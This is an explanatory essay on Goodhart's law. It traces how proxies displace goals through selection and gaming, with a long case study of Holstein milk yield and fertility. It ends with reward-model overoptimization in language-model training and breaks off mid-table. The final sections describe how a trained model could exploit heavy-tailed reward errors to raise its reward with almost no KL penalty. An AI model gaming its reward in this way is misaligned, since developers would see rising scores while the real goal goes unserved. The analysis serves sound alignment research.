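# Why a well-measured proxy can displace the slower goal it was adopted to serve

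## Proxies, goals and selection

People and institutions often steer by a measure they can check quickly, because the result they want arrives late or is hard to see. Economists, sociologists, biologists and computer scientists have each described how the measure can keep improving while the result stalls or gets worse. The best-known name for this problem is Goodhart's law. Several other names are in use, but they do not all refer to the same thing.

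Suppose a university wants its researchers to produce durable knowledge, meaning findings that other people can still rely on in twenty years. It cannot wait twenty years to fill a post, so its hiring committee counts each applicant's published papers. Durable knowledge is the *goal*, and the paper count is a *proxy*, a measure that stands in for the goal because it is quicker or easier to check. This proxy is sensible because a researcher who has found nothing has little to publish, so among ordinary applicants, those with more papers probably have more findings.

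Hiring by paper count is a form of *selection*, which is any process that keeps, copies or strengthens some candidates over others according to a score. The candidates can be people, habits, laboratory methods or computer programs. *Selection intensity* is how far the chosen candidates' average score is above the average for all candidates, measured in standard deviations (the usual unit for how widely scores spread). Suppose applicants average ten papers each, with a standard deviation of four. The intensity is 0.5 if those hired average twelve papers, and 1.5 if they average sixteen. It can rise without any change in the hiring rule, because more people apply for each post.

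*Feedback delay* is the time from an action until someone can observe its effect on the goal. The committee can read the paper count on the day an application arrives, but it finds out whether it hired well only after other researchers have tried to build on the hire's work, perhaps ten or twenty years later. By then it has filled many more posts by the same rule.

*Displacement* is the state in which selection on the proxy outweighs selection on the goal, so the proxy keeps rising while the goal stalls or falls. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth describes how this might happen in a university department. At first, maximising the number of publications makes the research more successful. But time is limited and the count does not measure significance or originality, so the department starts to sacrifice them for more publications. It ends up sending journals many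 versions of the same paper, and the count keeps rising as the research gets worse.

### Selection, learning and deliberate response

A department can reach that point through quite different processes. In the simplest, nobody changes how they work. Some applicants split their results into many thin papers, perhaps because their supervisors did, and others write one long paper every three years. The committee hires more of the applicants with many papers, and after enough rounds of hiring they make up most of the department. Evolutionary models of science describe the same process, except that research methods are selected instead of applicants.

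Learning can have the same effect within a single career. A researcher who has no idea how hiring committees decide might still develop a habit of writing short papers, because they come out quickly and are followed by praise or a grant, while a long project brings nothing for years. Reinforcement learning, a method of training AI systems, similarly strengthens whatever behaviour came before a high numerical reward.

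*Gaming* means deliberately raising the proxy by means that do not serve the goal, as when a researcher reads the hiring criteria and splits a finished paper into three. A deliberate response can also be honest. Economists who study multitask incentives, for example, look at employees who have several duties and spend more of their time on the one that pays. *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (John, Caldwell and colleagues, 2024) recounts a well-known story of gaming from Hanoi. In 1902 the French colonial government, afraid of plague, offered a reward for every dead rat. When the corpses became a nuisance, it paid for tails instead. Residents brought in thousands of tails, but rats without tails began to appear around the city, and some people bred rats for the bounty.

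Deliberate response is the only one of these processes that requires anyone to know about the proxy. John and colleagues use peacocks as an example. A peahen that picks a mate by his display may act as if she were pursuing fit offspring, but she need not have that goal in mind, and the peacock did not plan his tail. They argue that one mechanism underlies all these cases: whenever a system promotes candidates on an imperfect proxy, a pressure arises that pushes the proxy away from the goal. But the proxy does not always displace the goal. In an interview with the University of Bonn (2023), one of them pointed out that a firm whose internal indicators led it to make unusable products would not survive in a competitive market.

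Gaming and selection need different remedies. A university that hides its criteria, or punishes people who split their work into more papers, may reduce gaming, but it will not stop a department from filling up with prolific people who never knew the criteria.

### What Goodhart, Campbell and Strathern claimed

Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, made the original claim about monetary policy in 1975, at a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney. Central banks wanted to control inflation, and in the early 1970s many began to guide policy by a more immediate measure, a monetary aggregate, which is the total amount of money in the economy under a chosen definition. Britain adopted a new system of monetary management in 1971. In *Problems of Monetary Management*, a reprint of the Sydney paper, Goodhart (1984) called the experience that followed troublesome and at times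 unhappy.

In *Goodhart's law* (2018), a later account posted on a blog, Goodhart explained what had prompted the remark. Each country tended to target the monetary aggregate that had so far moved most steadily with incomes, and hence with inflation. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the breakdown seemed worst for the aggregates that countries had targeted. This led him to the law that an observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for ...".

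Steele (1999) explains in *What is Goodhart's Law?* that these regularities are real, not flukes in the data, but depend on the institutions of the period that produced the data. Sales of wedding rings in April may well predict weddings in June and, more loosely, births a year or so later. A government that restricted ring sales to slow population growth would find that people can marry without rings and have children without marrying.

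Goodhart called the law a "humorous, throwaway line" with no deeper analysis behind it, and more than one cause could explain the observation. People may change their behaviour once the authorities start to act on a relationship. This is the core of the Lucas critique, a similar argument by the economist Robert Lucas, who went on to suggest solving the problem by building people's likely reactions into the forecast. The relationship may also weaken without anybody reacting. If a country picks the steadiest-looking of several relationships, that relationship will have looked steady partly by luck, and when the luck ends it will weaken more than the others. The law does not imply that inflation gets worse, because a relationship can collapse while inflation stays the same.

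Donald Campbell, an American psychologist, came to the problem through the evaluation of social programmes. In *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976), he argued that the more a society relies on a number for its decisions, the more pressure people will put on that number and the more it will distort the activity it was meant to track. He presented a version of the paper in Hungary in May 1974, before the Sydney conference, and Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, gives him priority.

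Campbell's police example shows how judging people by a statistic can corrupt both the statistic and the work it measures. Some cities judged their police departments by the share of crimes they solved. Officers could raise that share by not recording complaints, which made the statistic less accurate. They could also raise it through plea bargaining, which corrupted justice as well. A burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to other unsolved burglaries, including, it seems, some he had not committed. Campbell also compared the vote count and the census in Chicago. People trusted the census more, even though it had hardly any safeguards and the vote had elaborate ones. Campbell thought they were right to, because jobs, money and power had long depended on the vote, while almost nothing had depended on the census.

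Campbell admitted that this evidence was mostly anecdotal. His argument also depends entirely on people having something to gain, so it does not cover a hiring rule that changes a department without putting pressure on anyone. Nor does it establish how much use of a proxy is too much.

The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later wrote the sentence that most people now quote as Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a ..." It appeared in a 1997 article about the audit of British universities and sharpened a phrase of Keith Hoskin's. One of her examples was the upper second, a good but common class of degree. The more everyone expects students to get one, the less it reveals about any particular student. Strathern's wording is much broader than Goodhart's, which probably explains its success, but read literally it is only about the measure. It doesn't explain what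 happens to education or why a measure gets worse when it becomes a target. In the same article, Strathern also made the stronger claim that audit has a life of its own and "jeopardizes the life it audits".

### Four ways for the link to break

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms behind the law. Garrabrant had introduced them in an earlier post, *Goodhart Taxonomy*, which illustrates all four with height as a proxy for basketball skill.

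- **Regressional.** Anyone who selects on an imperfect proxy also selects on the difference between the proxy and the goal. Height helps, but a random person of seven feet would probably lose to a much shorter star.
- **Extremal.** At extreme values of the proxy, the relationship that held in the ordinary range may no longer hold. Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8 feet 11 inches, needed leg braces to walk.
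- **Causal.** Someone raises the proxy by a route that does not raise the goal, or acts on the wrong end of a correlation. A person who wants to be taller takes up basketball.
- **Adversarial.** Other people learn what the proxy is and tie their own aims to it. Aspiring professionals lie about their height.

In the simplest regressional case, the proxy M equals the goal G plus random noise, so a very high M usually reflects both a high G and positive noise. Manheim and Garrabrant note that this happens with any inexact measure. Regressional and extremal effects require only selection. Causal effects require someone to intervene in the system, and adversarial effects require other agents with their own goals.

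*Goodhart Taxonomy* attributes the original law mainly to the adversarial mechanism, but that is not obvious. Steele's wedding rings are a causal case, in which nobody schemes against the government, and the lucky-run explanation of the monetary targets is regressional. Manheim and Garrabrant concede that their categories do not match what Goodhart and the others first discussed.

They define a Goodhart effect as a collapse, under optimisation, of the statistical relationship between proxy and goal. But a proxy can become less informative without harming the goal. In their example, the results of two school tests correlate. If a teacher trains general test-taking skills, the correlation will probably fall, but this does not necessarily leave anyone worse off. The regressional effect is similarly mild. High scores exaggerate how good the chosen candidates are, but the highest scorer is still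 the best bet if nothing else is going wrong.

The same is true of the university. If every applicant learns to publish twenty papers, the committee can no longer use the count to tell them apart, but the department may produce as much durable knowledge as before. Displacement, which is what needs explaining here, is worse because the committee keeps selecting by the count, the count keeps rising, and less of the work lasts.

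### Goal displacement in organisations

Sociologists described something close to this decades before Goodhart spoke in Sydney. In 1910–11 Robert Michels examined the German Social Democrats, a mass socialist party to which he had belonged. *Oligarchy* (Michels, 1966), excerpted from his book *Political Parties*, starts from the premise that workers are powerless without organisation. Ten thousand members cannot debate in one hall, so they elect delegates. As the delegates' work becomes more technical, the party needs salaried experts, and ordinary members can no longer check what the experts do. A party that workers founded to fight the rule of the few thus develops a ruling few of its own. Even the radicals accepted this, because they saw organisation as the only road to socialism and would rather give up democracy within the party than give up organisation.

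Michels considered this a sociological law. A weaker version has held up better. Jacobin's *Robert Michels Was a Flawed Theorist of Political Oligarchy* (2024) criticizes Michels but still grants that large parties tend to fall under the control of their professional staff.

Michels's case is about power as much as measures. The sociologist Robert Merton described something closer to the paper count. In *Social Theory and Social Structure*, Merton (1957) used the phrase "displacement of goals" for what happens when "an instrumental value becomes a terminal value". A bureaucracy needs officials who follow rules reliably, so it cultivates a sense of duty somewhat stronger than the work requires, much as an engineer builds a margin of safety into a bridge. Promotion by seniority and the prospect of a pension strengthen it. Officials then become attached to the rules themselves rather than to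 their purpose, and apply them even to cases that nobody foresaw when the rules were written.

Merton's example is Bernt Balchen, the Norwegian pilot of Admiral Byrd's flight over the South Pole. Balchen applied for American citizenship, which required five years of continuous residence. The naturalisation bureau held that the Antarctic expedition had interrupted his residence, although he had sailed under the American flag, as a valued member of an American expedition, to a place the United States had some claim to.

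In Merton's account of displacement, officials come to care about the rule for its own sake. That can happen to a hiring committee too, but displacement as defined above does not require it. Every member may still sincerely want durable knowledge while the department they are building produces less and less of it.

The usual explanations, that the proxy was a bad choice or that people cheat, look incomplete because a proxy can displace its goal without either. The central banks of the 1970s chose the monetary aggregates with the best records, and in Neth's department the publication count does real good at first. Many people do cheat, but selection among candidates who never change their behaviour can have the same effect. This leaves the question of why a proxy that the university adopted because it served the goal, and that did serve it for a time, should later displace it.

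## Why fast and precise measurement dominates selection

Animal breeders have long selected on proxies, and quantitative genetics, the study of traits that depend on many genes, gives them an exact theory of what happens when they do. Gaming also can't be the explanation when selection for milk damages something else, because cows do not know that farmers prefer the ones that give more milk.

### The response to selection

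A breeder wants parents with good genes but can only see their performance, which also depends on feed, illness and luck. An animal's *breeding value* is the part of its genetic merit that it passes on to its offspring. The *heritability* of a trait is the share of variation in performance that comes from differences in breeding value. If the chosen parents are 10 kilograms heavier than average and the heritability of weight is 0.3, their offspring should be about 3 kilograms heavier than average.

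The textbook chapter *Short-term Changes in the Mean* extends this rule to any measure a breeder might select on:

response per generation = intensity × accuracy × genetic spread

Intensity has the same meaning as in the hiring example. Keeping the top 25 percent of animals gives an intensity of 1.27, and keeping the top 5 percent gives 2.06. *Accuracy* is the correlation between the measure and the breeding value. For an animal's own record it equals the square root of the heritability, so a heritability of 0.25 gives an accuracy of 0.5. Genetic spread is the standard deviation of the breeding values. To get the response per year, breeders divide by the length of a cycle, which is the average age of the parents when their offspring are born:

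response per year = intensity × accuracy × genetic spread ÷ cycle length

Breeders can do little about the genetic spread, so they work on the other three quantities, which often conflict. The textbook compares two ways of choosing bulls for a trait with a heritability of 0.25. A breeder can use each bull's own record, or wait a year longer and judge the bull by his offspring. With only two offspring per bull, using the bull's own record gives almost twice as much progress per year. With twelve the methods tie, and with a very large number, judging by offspring is 1.5 times as fast. A slower measure can therefore give faster progress, but it has to be much more accurate.

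A cheap measure also allows more intense selection. Suppose a breeder can afford 500 measurements and needs 50 parents. If the breeder measures 500 animals once each, only the top tenth are kept, and the selection intensity is about 1.75. Measuring 100 animals five times each gives more reliable scores, but the breeder then has to keep half of them, and the intensity falls to 0.79.

### Progress on the goal through a proxy

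Selection on one trait usually changes others, because many genes affect more than one trait. Breeders call a change in an unselected trait a *correlated response*. It depends on the genetic correlation, which is the correlation between the breeding values of the two traits. Bruce Walsh's lecture notes *Selection on Multiple Traits* (2023) warn against relying on the visible correlation instead. The chosen parents may be well above average in the second trait because of a good environment, and their offspring may then be no better in it than others, or even worse.

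Let *r* be the genetic correlation between a proxy and a goal. When selection raises the average breeding value of the proxy by one standard deviation, the goal changes by *r* of its own standard deviations. This gives two yearly rates of progress on the goal:

through the proxy: intensity × proxy accuracy × *r* × goal's genetic spread ÷ proxy cycle

by direct selection: intensity × goal accuracy × goal's genetic spread ÷ goal cycle

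If the intensity is the same in both cases, dividing one by the other leaves

ratio = *r* × (proxy accuracy ÷ goal accuracy) × (goal cycle ÷ proxy cycle)

Suppose the accuracy of selection is 0.8 for the proxy and 0.4 for the goal, a cycle takes one year for the proxy and four for the goal, and the genetic correlation between them is 0.25. Selecting on the proxy then improves the goal 0.25 × 2 × 4 = 2 times as fast as selecting on the goal itself. Anyone who cared only about the goal would be right to adopt this proxy, even though the two are weakly related.

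Suppose both kinds of selection run at the same time, each at an intensity of 1, and their effects add. The table shows the yearly progress in each trait, in genetic standard deviations of that trait.

| Genetic correlation | Goal, through the proxy | Goal, directly | Goal, total | Proxy, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | +0.20 | +0.10 | +0.30 | +0.83 |
| 0 | 0 | +0.10 | +0.10 | +0.80 |
| −0.125 | −0.10 | +0.10 | 0 | +0.79 |
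| −0.25 | −0.20 | +0.10 | −0.10 | +0.78 |

The goal declines once its correlation with the proxy falls below −0.125. The proxy is twice as accurate and four times as fast, so selection on it is eight times as strong, and a correlation of −0.125 cancels all the direct selection on the goal. The speed and accuracy that made the proxy worth adopting also make it dangerous if the correlation turns slightly negative. Somebody who watches only the proxy will notice very little, because its progress slows by about 6 percent between the top and bottom rows, while the goal goes from rapid improvement to decline.

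This calculation assumes that the accuracies, spreads and correlation are constant, that errors in measuring the proxy are unrelated to the goal, and that the two kinds of selection are independent. In a real herd, however, each animal has only one age at breeding, and a place that goes to a good milker cannot go to a more fertile cow. The calculation also counts late gains in full, although many learners discount late rewards. Assuming equal intensity probably favors the goal, because breeders can score more candidates when the proxy is cheap to measure. If selection on the proxy is twice as intense, the threshold moves to −0.0625. If nobody selects on the goal, the threshold is zero, and any negative correlation makes the goal decline.

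### The Price equation

The breeder's formula depends on heritability, which hiring committees and training procedures do not have in the same sense. A more general result does without it. The geneticist Alan Robertson published part of this result in 1966, and George Price, a theorist of evolution, gave the full version in the early 1970s. Price wrote that the mathematics applied "not only to genetical selection but to selection in general". In the notation of Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, it is

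w̄ Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w Δz)

Here *z* is any property of the candidates, which may be animals, methods or firms, and *w* is the number of descendants or copies each candidate leaves. Bars denote averages, so Δz̄ is the change in the average of *z* from one generation to the next. The covariance Cov(w, z) is the part of the change due to selection, and it is positive if candidates with more of the property tend to leave more copies. The remaining term, E(w Δz), averages the difference in *z* between each candidate and its descendants, weighted by the number of copies. It covers all other causes of change, such as imperfect copying or a change in the food supply.

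Let *z* be the goal, and suppose that it has no influence on who survives or who is copied. Only the proxy *p* does, so that

w = constant + b × p + chance

where *b* is the strength of selection on the proxy and chance is unrelated to the goal. Then Cov(w, z) = b × Cov(p, z). Selection can change the goal only through the goal's covariance with the proxy. How much people value the goal does not enter the equation unless it affects which candidates they keep.

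Suppose two bulls have fertility scores of −1 and +1, which average zero. Farmers do not look at fertility, but they prefer the first bull for his daughters' milk, so he sires three quarters of the calves. If the calves match their fathers' fertility exactly, their average is 0.75 × (−1) + 0.25 × 1 = −0.5, even though no farmer selected against fertility.

The goal can also improve through the remaining term. A supervisor who trains students to be more careful than he is raises the quality of research even if the hiring committee ignores quality. But if copying is faithful, this term is zero and the covariance alone determines how the goal changes.

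Critics, including the mathematical biologist Martin Nowak, have dismissed the equation as a tautology. Frank agrees that it is an identity, true of any two populations whose members can be matched as ancestors and descendants. He argues that this makes it useful, because it separates the effect of selection from other causes of change without assuming anything about the particular case. But the equation cannot predict many rounds of selection on its own, because it calculates the change in the goal from the current generation's covariance, and selection may change that covariance.

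### How selection changes the correlation

Walsh names two sources of genetic correlation: genes that affect both traits, and genes that affect one trait each but are inherited together. Genes inherited together become separated over the generations, so a correlation that depends on them will fade. A correlation from genes that affect both traits is more stable, but selection changes how common those genes are.

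In an example with eight genes of equal effect, five have a variant that raises both the proxy and the goal, and three have a variant that raises the proxy but lowers the goal. If all eight vary equally among the animals, the genetic correlation is (5 − 3) ÷ 8 = 0.25, as in the worked example. Selection on the proxy and selection on the goal both favour the five helpful variants, so these tend to spread faster. Once every animal carries a variant, it no longer contributes to differences between animals and drops out of the correlation. When three of the five are universal, two helpful genes and three harmful ones still vary. The correlation is then (2 − 3) ÷ 5 = −0.2, and the goal declines at the accuracies and cycle lengths above.

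The proxy can therefore serve the goal at first and harm it later without any change in the selection rule. The example exaggerates how quickly this happens, though. If nearly all the selection is on the proxy, all eight variants spread at similar rates and the correlation falls slowly. A breeder who selects on the proxy alone does not distinguish between the two kinds of gene. The correlation among the chosen parents still shrinks towards zero, because their proxy scores are all high and so vary less than those of the whole population did.

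The cattle gene *DGAT1* seems to fit the pattern. It has the largest confirmed effects on milk production, yet Ma, Sonstegard and colleagues (2019) found in *Genome changes due to artificial selection in U.S. Holstein cattle* that the frequencies of its variants had hardly changed since the mid-1980s. This is apparently because the variant that raises fat yield lowers milk and protein yields, and breeders wanted all three. Fertility is probably a similar case. Natural selection had favoured fertile animals for millions of years before anyone kept milk records, so variants that helped both milk and fertility have had plenty of time to become universal. The variation that remains is more likely to involve a trade-off between the two.

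The proxy may keep improving for a long time. Plant breeders in Illinois began selecting maize for oil content in 1896, when the average was 4.7 percent. By 2004 it had reached 22.1 percent, according to LibreTexts' open textbook *The Response to Phenotypic Selection*. Predictions about correlated traits are less dependable over such long periods. *Short-term Changes in the Mean* treats the standard equations as reliable for the first several generations, after which changes in gene frequencies make the response much harder to predict.

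### Milk and fertility in dairy cattle

The best-documented case of such a decline is the American Holstein, the black-and-white cow that dominates US dairying. Farmers wanted a profitable cow, which must give milk and become pregnant again after each calving, but for decades they selected mainly for milk.

Milk yield is much easier to select on than fertility. Its heritability was 0.28 for cows in their first lactation in a study of Korean Holsteins, *The effectiveness of genomic selection for milk production traits*. The official US fertility measure is daughter pregnancy rate, the percentage of non-pregnant cows that become pregnant in each 21-day period. Its heritability is 0.029, according to *Daughter Pregnancy Rate (DPR)* (2026), a guide from the Council on Dairy Cattle Breeding, which calculates the national evaluations. Almost all the observed difference between cows in this trait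 therefore comes from something other than breeding value. Breeders mostly judge a bull by his daughters, and averaging over daughters helps, but selection on fertility is still less accurate. By the formula in *Short-term Changes in the Mean*, thirty daughters give an accuracy of about 0.83 for milk and 0.42 for fertility, close to the figures in the worked example.

The difference in delay is smaller than in the example, because a cow's fertility record follows her first milk records by months, not years. Even a short delay can distort scores, though. In *Reintroducing Reproductive Performance Traits* (2026), the council reports that at every evaluation from December 2023 to December 2024, the scores of more than 55 percent of bulls fell under its old system, when about half should have risen. Daughters who conceived quickly tended to enter the data before those who did not, which presumably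 inflated young bulls' scores. The council now leaves out a daughter's record until 36 months after her birth.

For most of the twentieth century, dairy breeders gave fertility no weight in selection. According to the review *Genetic control of reproduction in dairy cows under grazing conditions*, they correctly thought that concentrating on milk would bring faster progress in milk. They also thought that better management would make up for any loss of fertility, which was "in hindsight, not true".

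Ma and colleagues report that between 1964 and 2004, annual milk yield per cow rose by 79 percent, from 6,309 to 11,324 kilograms, while cows came to take about 30 days longer to conceive. Both trends were nearly linear. Veterinary costs also rose, and the researchers suspect that selection for milk had weakened the cows' immunity too.

The genetic correlation behind the fall in fertility was small. *Breeding Dairy Cattle for Female Fertility and Production* cites estimates of −0.18 and −0.15 between protein yield and two measures of fertility. If breeders had selected equally on both traits, fertility might not have fallen, since the accuracies differ by a factor of about two and the cycles hardly differ. But breeders gave fertility no weight, so a small negative correlation was enough to lower it.

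### How much of the decline was genetic

Farming changed a great deal over those forty years, so a national trend cannot separate the effects of genes from those of management. An experiment at the University of Minnesota partly separates them. Since 1964 the university has kept one line of Holsteins unselected and another selected for milk, under the same conditions. Ma and colleagues report that milk yield and pregnancy rate did not change in the unselected line, while both followed the national trend in the selected line. If worse management had caused the fall in fertility, the unselected cows' fertility should have fallen too.

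This is strong evidence, although it comes from a single university's herds. The same routine may also have suited the lower-yielding cows better, so better care might have recovered some of the loss in the others. The study's genetic evidence is more suggestive than conclusive. The researchers identified 234 regions of the genome that selection had affected and found known fertility genes in or near 125 of them. But selection had changed roughly 40 percent of the genome, so many fertility genes would lie in such regions by chance. The stronger genetic evidence is that the effects on milk and on pregnancy rate were more negatively correlated in the regions with fertility genes than in the genome as a whole.

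Official estimates also attributed most of the decline to genetics. In *Reproductive status of cows in Dairy Herd Improvement programs* (2016), the council reported that the time from calving to conception grew by 37 days between 1960 and 2000, and that genetics accounted for about 75 percent of the increase, or roughly 28 days.

That percentage now needs more caution. Many farmers choose to wait after calving before they breed a cow again. The old evaluation model assumed the same 50-day wait in every herd, with 20 days' grace, so a cow whose owner waited longer looked less fertile than she was. In August 2026 the council introduced a model that estimates the waiting period for each herd. The genetic trend for pregnancy rate, which had looked flat or falling, now rises. The council says of the change that "it does not mean biology has suddenly improved", and explains that the old model had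 wrongly attributed some effects of management to genetics.

The correction mostly concerns changes in farming over the past 20 to 25 years, so it casts more doubt on the apparent stagnation after 2000 than on the earlier decline. The Minnesota comparison does not depend on the national model. Most of the fall in fertility before 2000 was probably genetic, but the 75 percent figure may be too high.

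### Putting fertility into the index

Breeders responded with *index selection*, which ranks animals by a weighted sum of several traits. Denmark, Finland and Sweden had included fertility in their index since 1994, according to *Variance components and correlations of female fertility traits in Chinese Holstein population*. The United States began publishing evaluations of daughter pregnancy rate in 2003 and added the trait to its main index, Net Merit, that year.

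The effect follows from the two-trait version of the breeder's equation:

change in fertility = (genetic variance of fertility × selection on fertility) + (genetic covariance with milk × selection on milk)

Before 2003 there was essentially no selection on fertility, so nothing offset its negative covariance with milk. An index leaves that covariance in place but adds a positive quantity that can outweigh it, which makes progress in milk somewhat slower. Daughter pregnancy rate makes up only 2.1 percent of Net Merit today, though the index also gives weight to a long productive life, which infertile cows seldom have.

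Then the measurement improved. *Genomic selection* predicts an animal's breeding value from tens of thousands of genetic markers, using records from other animals whose markers are known. A breeder can score a calf soon after birth instead of waiting for its daughters to grow up. The first official US genomic evaluations came out in January 2009, and *Genomic selection in United States dairy cattle* reports that within a few years most breedings used bulls with no evaluated daughters. The breeding cycle for the fathers of bulls fell from about seven years to three.

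In *Changes in genetic selection differentials and generation intervals*, García-Ruiz and Cole (2016) estimated that yearly genetic gains rose by 50 to 100 percent for yield traits and three- to fourfold for traits with low heritability. The trend in fertility went from near zero to strongly favourable, though these estimates predate the new model. In *The impact of genomic selection on genetic diversity and genetic gain*, Doublet, Croiseau and colleagues (2019) found that yearly gains in three breeds in France had risen by 33 to 71 percent while cycles became 1.7 to 2 times shorter.

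Shorter cycles alone could not have stopped the decline in fertility, because they speed up the response to selection in both milk and fertility. If the index had still ignored fertility, they would have made it fall faster. Genomic selection helped because the index already gave fertility some weight and markers made predictions of fertility, the trait that had been hardest to measure, more accurate. Genomics raised the reliability of these predictions by 47 to 52 percent compared with predictions from an animal's parents alone, according to UW–Madison Extension's *Cow fertility in the post genomic era*.

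Farm records show a recovery as well. Another edition of the Council on Dairy Cattle Breeding's report on reproduction shows that Holsteins went from 2.5 inseminations per conception to 2.0 over eleven years. Not all of this is genetic. The review *Factors That Optimize Reproductive Efficiency in Dairy Herds* reports that actual pregnancy rates have risen more since 2000 than genetic merit has, and attributes part of the rise to management, including programmes that time insemination with hormones. Genes still make a large difference within a herd. In one study that the review describes, all the cows had the same reproductive management. First-time mothers in the best quarter for genetic fertility became pregnant 30 days earlier than those in the worst, a difference about as large as the whole decline from 1964 to 2004.

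Daughter pregnancy rate is still a proxy for fertility. *Targeted use of automated estrus detection and strategies to improve fertility outcomes* notes that a cow can score well because she ovulates sooner after calving, because she needs fewer inseminations, or because she shows stronger signs of heat and farm staff notice. Strong signs of heat matter much less on a farm that times insemination with hormones.

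Faster selection has also increased inbreeding, a harm that builds up slowly. *Inbreeding and runs of homozygosity before and after genomic selection* found that the average inbreeding coefficient of North American Holsteins, estimated from their DNA, rose from 0.12 in 2011 to 0.15 in 2016.

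## What harder selection on a proxy does to the goal

In the breeder's equation, doubling the intensity of selection at a given accuracy doubles the response, so if mild selection advances the goal, harsher selection advances it more. This can fail in other settings, because harsh selection picks only the very highest scorers, and their scores may be due to something other than the goal.

### The proxy as goal plus error

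In the earlier model, the proxy is the goal plus an error, M = G + E. For the university, G is the durable knowledge an applicant will produce, and E is everything else that affects the paper count, such as luck, the field's customs and a habit of splitting results across several papers. Suppose G and E are independent and each follows a normal distribution (the bell curve) with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

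The proxy then has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The top 1 percent of applicants average 2.67 standard deviations above the mean, which is 3.77 on the proxy. Because the goal and the error vary equally, each accounts for half of that score, so the chosen applicants average 1.88 on the goal. They are still far better than a random draw, and selecting only the top 0.1 percent would raise the average on the goal to 2.38.

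Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, prove the general rule for independent normal variables that average zero:

expected goal = proxy score × goal variance ÷ (goal variance + error variance)

A noisier proxy makes this line shallower but can't make it slope downwards, so under these assumptions harder selection always helps the goal.

### Error with a heavier tail than the goal

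The tail of a distribution describes how quickly extreme values become rare. A normal variable exceeds its average by six standard deviations about once in a billion draws. In a *heavy-tailed* distribution, the probability of extreme values shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve. For example, a variable that follows Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom exceeds its average by six standard deviations about once in a thousand draws.

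The table shows the average goal value of the chosen candidates when the error follows this distribution and everything else stays the same.

| Share of candidates chosen | Average goal, normal error | Average goal, heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.24 | 1.29 |
| 1% | 1.88 | 1.22 |
| 0.1% | 2.38 | 0.53 |
| 0.01% | 2.80 | 0.24 |

With heavy-tailed error, the goal peaks at about 1.4, when the committee takes roughly the top 3 or 4 percent. As selection gets stricter, it falls back towards the average of all applicants. An extreme proxy score can come from an excellent candidate or from an ordinary one with a freak error. When freak errors are much more common than excellent candidates, nearly everyone at the very top is ordinary.

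Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that if the goal and the proxy's error are independent, and the error's tail is sufficiently heavier than the goal's, the average goal of those above a cutoff returns to the population average as the cutoff rises. They call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart, although the goal ends up no worse than without selection. If the error's tail is instead thinner than any exponential and the goal has no upper limit, the average goal grows without limit.

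### Why a penalty for departing from the original model can fail

Developers often train language models against a *reward model*, a trained model that scores outputs in place of human judges. The reward model is a proxy for what people want, and it is most reliable on outputs like those it learned from. Developers therefore usually subtract from its score a penalty for moving away from the original language model. The usual penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, measured in nats. To compute it, they take the natural logarithm of the ratio of an output's probability under the new model to its probability under the original, and average this over the new model's outputs.

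Kwa and colleagues show that this penalty fails when the reward has a heavy tail. Suppose that 1 in t³ of the original model's outputs gets a reward above t. For t = 1,000, that is one in a billion. A new model that produces such outputs 1 percent of the time, and otherwise behaves as before, raises the average reward by about 10 with a penalty of about 0.15 nats. For t = 1,000,000, it needs such an output only once in 100,000 to get the same rise, and the penalty drops to 0.0003 nats. By producing even rarer outputs with higher rewards, it can reach any average reward with almost no penalty. Nearly all its outputs are unchanged, so it serves the goal about as well as before. With a light tail, where the probability of a reward above t falls like e⁻ᵗ, the penalty would be about 10 nats for both values of t.

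This result holds even if goal and error are not independent. But it only proves that such models exist, and training might not find one. The opposite result, that weakening the penalty lets the goal rise without limit when tails are light, requires independence.

Replacing KL with the Rényi divergence, which penalizes boosting rare, high-scoring outputs more heavily, could help. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proves that the reward then can't grow without limit for a broad class of heavy tails. Developers can also cap the reward, but this works poorly when the goal itself has a heavy tail. As Kwa and colleagues point out, capping the reward would give a stock-trading system no incentive to pursue huge gains or avoid huge losses.

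### Error that rises as the goal falls

So far the goal has lost its gains but never fallen below its starting point. For that, goal and error must be related. If both are normal, let *a* be the variance of the goal, *b* the variance of the error and *c* their covariance. The goal then changes with the proxy at the rate

(a + c) ÷ (a + b + 2c)

Suppose the error has a standard deviation of 2 and a correlation of −0.75 with the goal, so that a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5. The proxy has the same spread as in the first example, and the top 1 percent again average 3.77 on it, but they average −0.94 on the goal. A committee that looked only at paper counts could not tell this department from the one that averaged 1.88 on the goal.

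A negative rate requires the error to vary more than the goal. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) assume the opposite, and so find that the goal always rises when the variables are normally distributed. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) had distinguished a weak law, under which pushing the proxy too far is useless, from a strong one, under which it does harm. Majka and El-Mhamdi add a *benign* case, in which the proxy stops being informative among the chosen candidates but the goal keeps rising. They find this with normal variables, where the correlation between proxy and goal among those above the cutoff shrinks to zero, as it does among the selected parents in a herd. A hiring committee that finds no relation between paper counts and later success among its own staff therefore can't conclude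 that the count is doing harm.

Their strong case is a constructed example in which the goal is never negative, and the error has a heavy tail and tends to be large when the goal is small. As selection on the proxy gets harder, the average goal falls to zero, its lowest possible value. It falls faster when the error's tail is lighter, because a very large error is then even stronger evidence of a very small goal. This reverses the pattern for independent errors, so the weight of the tail alone does not determine how much damage selection does.

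In the normal model, a proxy that harms the goal correlates negatively with it from the start, so anyone who checked would reject it. For a proxy to help at first and harm later, its relationship to the goal must be different at high proxy values. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small example with three possible outputs.

| Output | How often the model produces it | True quality | Proxy score |
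|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
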